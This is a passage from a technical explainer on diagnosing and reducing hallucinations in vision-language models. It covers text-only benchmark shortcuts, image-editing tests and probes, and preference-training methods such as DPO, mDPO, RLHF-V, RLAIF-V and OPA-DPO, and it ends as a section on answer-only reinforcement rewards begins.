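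This ratio overstates how much the text gives away, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 80% with images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 63%. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions in the version they used. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio. The table applies this to MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 college-level questions with four options each, using the paper's own counts:

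| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 76.0% | 68.0% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy without images | 47.9% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
| Mirage score | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| Share kept after subtracting 25% for chance | 45% | 57% | 35% |

The corrected shares are still large, since the designers of MMMU-Pro had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

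Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Of the three models, it was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them on all three benchmarks with published counts. It may use images more than the other two, or it may more often decline to answer without one, which counts as a wrong answer here.

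The researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. They removed every image. On ReXVQA's private test questions, the model beat all the leading image-and-text models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that could be hard to tell from the reference explanations.

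The model learned which answers tend to be right in ReXVQA from cues in how the questions and options are written, not how to read X-rays. Unlike the radiologists, it had practiced on 100,000 sample questions. This result counts against the benchmark, because a high score by any model trained on its public questions is very weak evidence that the model can read an X-ray.

A benchmark designer who tests only by telling the model to guess will miss questions that it can answer from text. Designers often remove the image, tell the model so, and ask for its best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks with this instruction than when the image was removed without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, scores were better with silent removal in 23 subjects, better with the instruction in five, and tied in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that models work in two different modes, and that the guessing mode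 doesn't use hidden patterns in the benchmark. Their evidence is indirect. The instruction also asked the model to give its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way, though this doesn't affect the practical conclusion.

### Cleaning a benchmark

B-Clean, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose, removes those questions from an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
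2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training set, and delete the test questions it gets right too.
4. Run all the models, with images, on what is left.

They applied it without the third step:

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
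| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on MMMU-Pro and on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam benchmark. These swaps are weak evidence that the original rankings were wrong, because the two models were then only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on every benchmark before and after cleaning.

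B-Clean also removes good questions when a model guesses the right answer by luck. If three models guessed at random and independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). Real models tend to make the same guesses, so the share removed by luck is lower than 58%, but luck probably still explains a good part of the 75% of MMMU-Pro that B-Clean removed.

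Cleaning also biases the sample, because it deletes questions whose text points to the right answer but keeps those whose text points to a wrong one. A model that combines sensible expectations with evidence from the image will therefore look worse than it is. This may partly explain why all three models fell to roughly chance level on MicroVQA's five-option questions.

Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Adding a model means repeating the cleaning, which leaves fewer questions each time. B-Clean therefore suits a buyer with a shortlist of three models, but it cannot give a model a lasting score.

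### Swapping the image

Removing the image also changes the form of the input, which alone may change how a model answers. Replacing it with a different image keeps the form the same.

To test whether a model's answers come from the image, a developer can ask for the collar colour in 100 dog photographs, then swap the photographs so that every right answer changes and ask again. Suppose the model was right 80 times the first time. If 60 of those answers change to match the new photograph, 15 stay the same and five change to another wrong colour, then about 15 of the 80 right answers probably never depended on the photograph. The developer should also run the original photographs twice to see how many answers change without a swap.

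The obvious test with X-rays is to swap two patients' films and leave the rest of the request unchanged. If the request mentions heart failure and the model reports an enlarged heart with either film, it is getting the finding from the text. The same test shows how the model would respond if someone attached the wrong patient's film.

A swap changes everything in the picture at once, so it cannot show which part of the picture the model was relying on.

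### Changing one fact

Developers can test whether the answer comes from the image by changing a single detail, such as turning a dog's blue collar red. Edits that contradict the model's expectations are harder for it and more informative. Red and blue are both ordinary colours for a collar, but a dog with five legs contradicts nearly everything the model has learned about dogs. If the model still counts four legs, either it is relying on its prior over the image or the visual tokens are too coarse to show the extra leg.

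Editing leaves traces, however, and a model may react to a smudge rather than to the missing object. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, deal with this by giving every misleading edit a matched control. They measure how far a model relies on a cue, meaning some feature of the input that can suggest the wrong answer:

$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control})$$

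One study tested reliance on the scene by erasing an object from a photograph, keeping the things that usually appear with it, and asking whether the object was there. The control question was about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. A model that says "yes" to everything gets both questions wrong, so it scores zero for reliance on the scene. To test reliance on text, the study added a sentence denying that a visible object was there. The control was a sentence that agreed with the picture. In the two models checked, harmless edits shifted the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

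The scores also predicted failures on unedited pictures. Across 18 open models, the ranking by reliance on the scene resembled the ranking by hallucination on ordinary COCO photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order. A version that used single pasted words predicted which models would be misled by real handwritten stickers on objects. The correlation was 0.76 over 30 models, and 0.93 over the nine that were not used to design the score. The method did less well on the web images from DASH, the search for pictures that reliably cause false reports. A model's general tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor on those images, at 0.70 against 0.59.

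Reliance on the scene was a poor predictor of reliance on text. The correlation between them was −0.34, with a margin of error that included zero. A single grounding score can therefore hide the weakness that matters for a given job. A tool that reads scanned forms needs to resist misleading text, while one that checks whether safety equipment is in place needs to resist misleading scenes.

Mohammad and Younis use the measure to choose a model for a new set of images without running every candidate on it. They predict each model's error as

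$$\text{predicted error} = \text{ordinary error} + R \times d$$

where *d* is the share of new questions on which the cue misleads. With several cues, they add one such product for each. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.30, and model B has 10% and 0.05. If the cue never misleads, A is better. If it misleads on half the questions, A's predicted error is 20% and B's is 12.5%. The two are equal when *d* is 0.2.

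They registered their predictions before testing the method on new images in which 80% of the questions were misleading. Choosing a model by this score instead of by ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections. It made no clear difference on COCO, where most of the models already handled the misleading questions well.

The score also depends on labels, because the separate detector that estimates *d* needs 650 to 1,200 labelled images for calibration. Testing the candidates directly on 650 labelled images would have worked almost as well on the two collections. The score saves labelling when one set of labelled images can be reused for many different test sets. The evidence so far covers only yes/no questions about objects, not colours, counts or the severity of a finding.

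### Enlarging the relevant region

If a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, the next step is to crop the image to the legs, enlarge it and ask again. A correct answer this time suggests that the visual tokens were too coarse before.

Cropping and enlarging part of an image can help because it spreads small details over more visual tokens. In a model with 16-pixel patches that merges each 2 × 2 block, one visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. A collar 24 pixels wide in a 640 × 480 photograph fits inside a single token, mixed with fur and grass. Cropping a 160 × 120 region around it and enlarging the crop to 640 × 480 makes the collar 96 pixels wide, or three tokens. If the model shrinks every image on entry, as MedGemma does, cropping from the original file also restores detail lost in the shrinking, though enlarging cannot add detail the camera didn't record.

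Cropping also removes the rest of the scene, which may have been suggesting the wrong answer, so the tester can mistake why the crop helped. To separate this effect from that of enlargement, the developer can blank out everything around the region without enlarging it. If that alone corrects the answer, the surrounding scene was the problem, and a higher resolution will not help much. If only enlarging corrects it, the natural fix is higher resolution or a tool that lets the model crop the image itself.

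### Putting a false premise in the question

"What colour is the ball beside the dog?" takes for granted that there is a ball. Anthropic's test of false premises in the Mythos Preview card, which uses text only, asks about each made-up thing in two ways, and the design carries over easily to images. The direct question asks whether the thing exists, and the indirect one assumes that it does. The pattern of replies narrows down the cause:

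| "Is there a ball?" | "What colour is the ball?" | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | "There is no ball" | No error |
| "No" | "Yellow" | The wording of the question overrides the image |
| "Yes" | "Yellow" | The model has the picture itself wrong; other tests must find out why |

When the model fails only on the indirect question, a better encoder is unlikely to help. The developer can train the model on questions with false premises, or have the software ask the direct question first. The instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which raised the mirage rate in the Stanford tests, works much like a false premise because it implies that there is evidence to see.

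Models differ in which kind of misleading text affects them. In an example from Mohammad and Younis, a misleading hint in the prompt changed LLaVA-1.5's answer but not Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, while misleading text inside the picture changed only Qwen2.5-VL-3B's. A developer who tests only prompts could therefore approve a model that gives wrong answers when the image contains misleading text, such as a sticker.

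### Testing the encoder's output

A developer who has a copy of the model can check directly whether the visual tokens contain the answer. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact, such as collar colour, from the encoder's output alone. The developer trains the probe on labelled photographs, tests it on others, and compares its answers with the model's.

If the probe and the model both fail, the encoder is the likely weak point, and changes to decoding can do little. If the probe is right where the model is wrong, the information reached the language model but wasn't used. Running the same probe after the encoder, after the connector and at several layers of the language model shows roughly where the information is lost.

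A probe can overstate or understate the information available to the model. If most of the blue collars in the training photographs are on dogs lying on grass, the probe may learn to detect grass instead. Testing it on photographs that break this link, with blue collars indoors and red ones on grass, will expose that. When a probe fails, the information may still be present, because a simple classifier may be unable to extract what a large network can. The probe has also been trained on the exact question, while the model has not, which may explain part of any gap between them. A fair comparison therefore gives the model some labelled examples too.

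### Drift in long answers

All these tests treat the answer as a unit, but a caption may start from the image and end in habit. To follow this word by word, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, ran each model twice, once normally and once with the image features set to zero. For each token *w* they took the difference

$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid \text{image}, \text{text}) - \log p(w \mid \text{no image}, \text{text})$$

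A value near zero means that the word was about as likely given the text alone. On COCO photographs, the average for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.39 in the first half of the output to 0.07 in the second. With natural logarithms, the image made a typical word about 48% more likely in the first half and 7% more likely in the second. For Shikra, a model of about the same age, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

The values can fall because the caption already contains information from the image. Once it includes "a dog on the grass", the model can use those words to predict later ones even when run without the image. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped using the image, and later words may still be correct because they follow from earlier ones that came from it. Falling values are worrying only if errors rise at the same time.

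This study found a real but weak link between low values and errors. Among the tenth of words with the lowest values, 1.60% were hallucinated objects, compared with 0.43% in the second-highest tenth. As a detector of individual errors, the measure scored 0.588, little better than chance. The test used only 50 images. The measure could not track drift in a third model, InstructBLIP, because the way its connector feeds in the image kept the values close to zero throughout.

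A developer can look for drift with less work by counting errors by their position in the answer. If the errors cluster near the end, the developer can tell drift from difficulty by asking about the late objects first, in short separate questions. If the model now gets them right, the length of the answer was the problem. If it still gets them wrong, those objects were hard to begin with, and a shorter caption would only leave them out.

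## Training on corrected and preferred answers

A developer who has a model's weights can train it further on answers that match their images. This is worth trying when tests show that the language prior outweighs the image, or that the language model does not use what the visual tokens contain. The developer can train the model to copy good answers or to favour the better of two answers.

### Good answers to copy

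Supervised training raises the probability of each token in a reference answer. For an image *x*, a question *q* and an answer made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, it minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid x, q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If the training questions are only about things in the picture, a model can learn to answer "yes" to any question about an object. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 collection of about 400,000 examples generated by GPT-4, added questions about absent objects, with negative answers. These examples teach a model to answer "no" sometimes, but they do not necessarily teach it to look for the object. If the answer to "Is there a ball?" is always "no" in the training set, the model can learn to answer without using the picture. The training set therefore also needs the same question paired with a picture that shows a ball.

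*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared a model trained on LRV-Instruction with eight others. Of the LRV model's detailed captions, 32.3% mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, about half the rate of the early model LLaVA (63.0%). But 22.3% of all the objects it mentioned weren't in the image, not far below LLaVA's 29.5%. Shorter captions would produce this pattern, and the paper notes that the LRV model limits the length of its answers. When people checked 146 answers from each model for every kind of error, they found at least one error in 82.9% of the LRV model's answers, the highest rate of the nine. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in more than their training data and the researchers were presenting a rival method.

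The reference answers can also be wrong. Web captions mention things the picture does not show, and language models wrote many of the early training answers from text labels. A model trained on such text learns to hallucinate. To counter this, Yu and colleagues trained their base model, Muffin, on VQAv2, a set of short questions about photographs with human answers. The share of Muffin's answers with any error fell from 74.7% to 65.1%. The share with wrong numbers fell from 26.0% to 17.1%, but invented objects remained about as common (33.6% of answers before, 34.3% after).

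A correct caption can become wrong during training. Developers often crop training images at random to add variety, and a crop may cut out an object that the caption mentions, such as a ball. In the same study, random cropping raised the share of answers that gave a wrong position from 7.5% to 13.7%.

Even when the training text is perfect, supervised training never shows the model the mistakes it usually makes, so it lowers their probability only indirectly. A caption may also mention a detail too small for the visual tokens to capture, in which case training rewards the model for guessing.

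### How preference training works

Preference training uses two answers to the same question about the same image. For the dog photograph, the preferred answer might be "A dog lies on the grass" and the rejected one "A dog lies on the grass beside a ball".

The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then train the VLM to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the VLM close to its starting point:

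$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,q,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid x,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,q)}\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *a*, and both averages are taken over answers from the model being trained. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model has moved from the original.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no reward model. The best solution to the problem above has a known form, in which an answer's reward equals β times its log-ratio (the logarithm inside the second average) plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. DPO also assumes that the chance of somebody preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The shared term then cancels, leaving a loss that the developer can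 compute directly from the pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_w - h_l]\big), \qquad h = \log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid x,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,q)}$$

- $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred ("winning") and rejected ("losing") answers.
- $p_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training.
- $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
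- β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change in the log-ratios. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1,

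$$L = -\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [2 - (-3)]\big) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx -\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$$

As the gap between the log-ratios grows, the loss falls and the pair has less influence on further training.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give 0.47, even though the preferred answer has become less probable than it was at the start. Researchers have often seen this drop in practice.

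### The same loss without the image

The model can also reach a loss of 0.47 without using the photograph, for example by learning to avoid mentioning balls. If the developer replaces the photograph with a blank one, the log-ratios can still be +2 and −3, which gives the same loss. A model that has learned this will leave out the ball even when a photograph shows one.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested for this by running DPO twice on Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with all of them removed. They scored both versions on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions and uses GPT-4 to grade each answer from 0 to 6. The version trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

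This is good evidence that the images contributed little, but DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little gain for them to contribute to.

### Pairs that differ only in the image

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. The preferred image is the original photograph, and the rejected one is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The extra loss has the same form as before:

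$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(a_w, x) - h(a_w, x')]\big)$$

where *x* is the original, *x′* the crop and $a_w$ the preferred answer. If training has made the answer more probable by the same factor with both images, the two log-ratios are equal and this loss stays at 0.69. To lower it, the model must favour the answer more strongly when it has the full photograph.

A third term, called an anchor, penalises the model if it gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference model does. It would penalise the −1 and −6 case but not the +2 and −3 case.

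The table gives results for two models trained on the same 10,000 pairs. Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed captions of COCO photographs. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of an image's labelled objects that the description mentions.

| | Before | Standard DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny: captions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Bunny: descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
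| Bunny: objects covered (AMBER) | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: captions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | 34.7% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: objects covered (AMBER) | 51.8% | 55.1% | 52.4% |

The image pairs accounted for most of the improvement. Removing them raised Bunny's rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.3%, while removing the anchor raised it only to 34.3%.

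The choice of rejected image also mattered. Using an unrelated image instead of the crop gave a rate of 40.7%, probably because a model can spot an obvious mismatch without learning to check for specific objects, such as a ball.

Bunny improved most on questions with false premises, where its average score rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6. On questions about attributes, its score fell from 3.92 to 3.08. Each category has only about a dozen questions, but the pattern is plausible because a small crop tests whether most of the scene is present, not details such as the color of a collar.

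### Human corrections of the wrong words

In an ordinary preference pair, two long answers may differ in dozens of ways, and the loss does not show which difference made one answer better. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked people to rewrite only the wrong parts of an answer. The original and the corrected version then form a pair that differs only where the original was wrong.

The dataset contains corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%.

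The training also gives the corrected words extra weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer equally. RLHF-V uses a weighted average:

$$\log p(a) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(w_t) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(w_t)\Big]$$

with γ = 5 and *N* equal to the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 4 of 64 tokens are corrections, they make up 6% of an ordinary sum but 25% of this one.

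Training took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. The share of Muffin's detailed captions that contained an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% cut in hallucination, covers only objects and comes from the 146 answers that people checked. When all types of error are included, the share of wrong answers fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a cut of 26%.

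Half of that fall came from the earlier training on VQAv2, which had lowered the rate to 65.1%. Replacing the weighted average with ordinary DPO gave 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146. The corrections clearly helped, but the test is too small to show that the weighting helped too.

### Feedback from models

People cannot correct enough answers to cover every model and every kind of image, so researchers turned to models for feedback. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used open models for the whole procedure:

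1. The VLM answers the same prompt several times, with sampling.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The claims become yes/no questions. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. A judge model receives the image and each question. A claim counts as wrong if the judge gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
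5. In each pair, the answer with fewer wrong claims becomes the preferred one. The procedure drops pairs with very short preferred answers, so that on average the two sides differ by less than a word in length.
6. The VLM trains on the pairs with DPO, then generates new answers for the next round.

They ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a 34-billion-parameter judge, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight A100s and training took six. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. For OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model that served as its own judge, the share fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

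The gains were smaller when people checked the answers for all kinds of error. The share of wrong answers fell from 67.1% to 44.5% for LLaVA and from 52.7% to 35.6% for OmniLMM. Most of the large reduction was therefore in errors about the common objects that CHAIR counts.

The quality of the judge had a large effect on the result. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on pairs from different sources and asked people whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the rejected one:

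| Source of the preferences | People agreed | Captions with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|
| 34B judge, whole answer at once | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 34B judge, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 12B judge, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Existing GPT-4V ratings | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training achieved almost nothing when the judge rated whole answers. GPT-4V's ratings were slightly more accurate than the 12B judge's but led to a worse model. One likely reason is that GPT-4V rated answers from a dozen other VLMs, and many of their errors were not ones LLaVA tends to make.

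A second experiment supports this explanation. Training LLaVA on RLHF-V's human corrections of other models' answers gave a rate of 28.5%, while training it on pairs of its own answers to the same prompts gave 10.1%. When the researchers replaced the preferred answers in those pairs with the human corrections, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though the corrections were more accurate.

Relying on the model's own answers has a limit too. If every sampled answer mentions the ball, no pair contains a correct answer to prefer.

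### Corrections the model would write itself

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that models learn so little from accurate outside corrections because of the reference model. If the reference model gives a corrected answer almost no probability, DPO can make the loss very small long before the model being trained would ever write that answer.

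Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives its usual answer a probability of $e^{-40}$ and the correction $e^{-100}$. (Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so only the comparison matters.) Training then raises the correction to $e^{-50}$, a log-ratio of +50, and leaves the usual answer's probability unchanged. With β = 0.1 the loss is about 0.007, so this pair has almost no further influence on training, even though the usual answer is still about 22,000 times as probable as the correction.

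Their method, OPA-DPO, first makes the corrections probable and then applies DPO:

1. The VLM answers a set of prompts.
2. GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. The VLM trains on the corrected answers, and on reference answers to the same prompts, in the ordinary supervised way.
4. The resulting model becomes the reference for DPO. The loss combines text pairs, image pairs in which 30% of the rejected image's pixels are masked, and an anchor.

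The experiment used 4,800 examples from the RLAIF-V data. The table separates the effects of the two kinds of training on LLaVA-1.5-7B and includes RLAIF-V's model, which Yang and colleagues retested:

| | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Objects covered (AMBER) | Captions with an invented object (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Supervised training only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
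| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |

Supervised training on corrections of the model's own answers cut hallucinations on AMBER about as much as preference training did, and coverage did not fall. A developer who cares as much about missed findings as about invented ones might reasonably use only the supervised training.

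The paper's abstract gives OPA-DPO's lead over RLAIF-V as 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench. These are shares of the original model's error rate. In percentage points, the leads are 4.6 and 3.0, and the second amounts to nine captions out of 300. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, with hallucinations in 38% of its answers compared with 45% of OPA-DPO's.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a model can never learn an answer through DPO if the reference model gives it almost no probability. This is strictly true only at zero probability, and a language model gives every token some probability. Their own preference-only version reduced hallucinations by a third on AMBER, and the pairs that RLAIF-V collected from OmniLMM also improved four other models. Models can therefore learn from answers from other sources, though they seem to learn less per example.

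### Checking the pairs and weighting errors by severity

A corrected answer may still mention a ball that isn't in the image, introduce a new error or drop a correct detail. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) therefore checked preference pairs before training on them, and required a larger gap between the two answers when the rejected one contained a serious error.

They started with 8,386 pairs released with HSA-DPO, an earlier method that also uses severity. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, judged whether the preferred answer in each pair was clearly better supported by the image. A pair passed if either judge approved. LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the preferred answers in the other pairs, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the repairs.

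The judges rejected 568 pairs, of which the repair step recovered 244. Adding two worked examples to the judges' instructions more than doubled the number of rejections, to 1,254. Because the verdicts depend this much on the prompt, they are a weak guarantee of quality. The judges are also instructed not to reject an answer just for being shorter, and the approved answer in one of the worked examples leaves out the incorrect details rather than correcting them. Training on pairs like that can teach a model to leave out details.

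The severity score *S* is the average over the errors in the rejected answer, with 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for major. It enters the loss as a margin:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_w - h_l - \lambda\,\tfrac{S}{3}\big]\Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5,\ \beta = 0.1$$

For the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3, a major error raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.493. The gradient with respect to the log-ratios is only about 2% larger for a major error than for a minor one, so with these settings the method barely distinguishes between a wrong collar colour and an invented person.

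The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are about what that small difference would suggest:

| | Before | Standard DPO | HSA-DPO | Checked pairs with severity margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 53.0% | 37.7% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | 35.9% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Objects covered (AMBER) | 51.7% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
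| F1 on POPE's adversarial set | 84.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% |

Standard DPO on the unchecked pairs produced nearly all of the improvement. The version with worked examples for the judges, which isn't in the table, did worse than standard DPO on both hallucination measures. Alqahtani and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't have people check the pairs, so differences of a point or two between the trained versions mean little. They also changed the checking, the repairs and the margin together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

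Alqahtani and colleagues still used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so their experiments do not show how much preference training would improve a current model, whose developers have probably already used some form of it.

### Labels and judges

RLHF-V needed people to correct about 3,700 segments. That is manageable for everyday photographs, but X-rays would need radiologists to make the corrections. A developer can check whether more labels are worth buying by training on half of the existing ones and comparing the result with training on all of them. For OPA-DPO, increasing the data from 2,400 to 4,800 examples lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 15.1% to 11.6%, so more data was still helping in that range.

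Using a model as the judge replaces most of the human labour, but the judge's mistakes pass to the model being trained. If the judge cannot tell a breathing tube from a feeding tube, it will sometimes prefer the wrong report, and DPO will make that error more probable. Without answers labelled by people, these errors are hard to detect if a similar model also scores the final test, because both models may accept the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues had people count RLHF-V's hallucinations on MMHal-Bench after finding that GPT-4 could not detect them reliably from the benchmark's text labels. The mDPO and OPA-DPO papers use GPT-4 for that count.

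### Vaguer answers

A model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims, for example by writing shorter captions. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists AMBER results for three preference-trained models and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The three models have hallucination rates of 15.5% to 16.6%, compared with 36.4% for LLaVA, but their coverage is also lower, at 47.8% to 50.2% compared with 51.0%. The comparison is rough because another row in the same table appears to come from a larger model.

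The cost can be greater on yes/no questions. On POPE's adversarial set, Yang and colleagues report that OPA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's precision from 89.1% to 95.6% while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Since half of the 3,000 questions have the answer "yes", these figures imply the following counts:

| | Before | After OPA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Absent objects reported | 146 | 47 |
| Present objects missed | 306 | 475 |

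After the training, the model made 99 fewer false reports but missed 169 more objects. Some of the extra misses may reflect wrong labels in POPE, which mostly affect the "yes" questions. In a tool that looks for fractures, a similar shift could do more harm than good. Recall and the share of "yes" answers reveal this shift, but the hallucination rate alone shows only the improvement.

DPO's log-ratio is also inherently biased toward short answers. Yu and colleagues used the log-ratios from RLAIF-V's 12B model to choose the best of 64 answers by LLaVA. The chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones. When they divided each log-ratio by the length of the answer, the chosen answers were instead 3.9 words longer.

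RLAIF-V matches the lengths of the two answers in each training pair, which removes the most obvious incentive to write less but doesn't prevent vagueness. "The dog looks happy in this lovely setting" is as long as a sentence about the collar and the bench, but it contains little that the judge can mark wrong, because the claim-splitting step drops opinions.

### Other kinds of image

The hallucination tests in these studies consist mainly of everyday photographs, and so does much of the training data. A model that has learned not to describe absent objects in such photographs may still report a breathing tube that isn't in an X-ray. RLAIF-V's models improved slightly on MMStar, a general benchmark of 1,500 questions (from 33.3% to 35.4% for LLaVA), which suggests that the training did not damage other abilities, but does not show that hallucinations fell on unfamiliar images.

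Developers can detect weak transfer by reporting the change in error rate separately for each kind of image. If the rate of invented objects falls by half on COCO photographs but stays level on scanned forms, what the model learned about photographs has not carried over to forms. The comparison should also include coverage, because the model may become more cautious on new images without becoming more accurate.

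The obvious approach is to train on the target images, using preferred answers that each image supports. A radiologist's report, for example, may refer to earlier X-rays or the patient's history. If a developer uses the report as the preferred answer for a single X-ray without removing those references, preference training will make the model more likely to invent similar ones. The right image is also always present in these pairs, so a model that must handle failed uploads needs separate training on blank and wrong images.

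## Training step-by-step reasoning to stay tied to the image

Many current VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the question has a short answer that a program can check, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, training needs neither human preferences nor a judge model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

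Because the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess from the text earns the same reward as a correct reading of the image.

### How answer-only rewards work

The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model answers the same question about the same image several times, with sampling.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward *R* of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
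3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which compares the attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it in the others.

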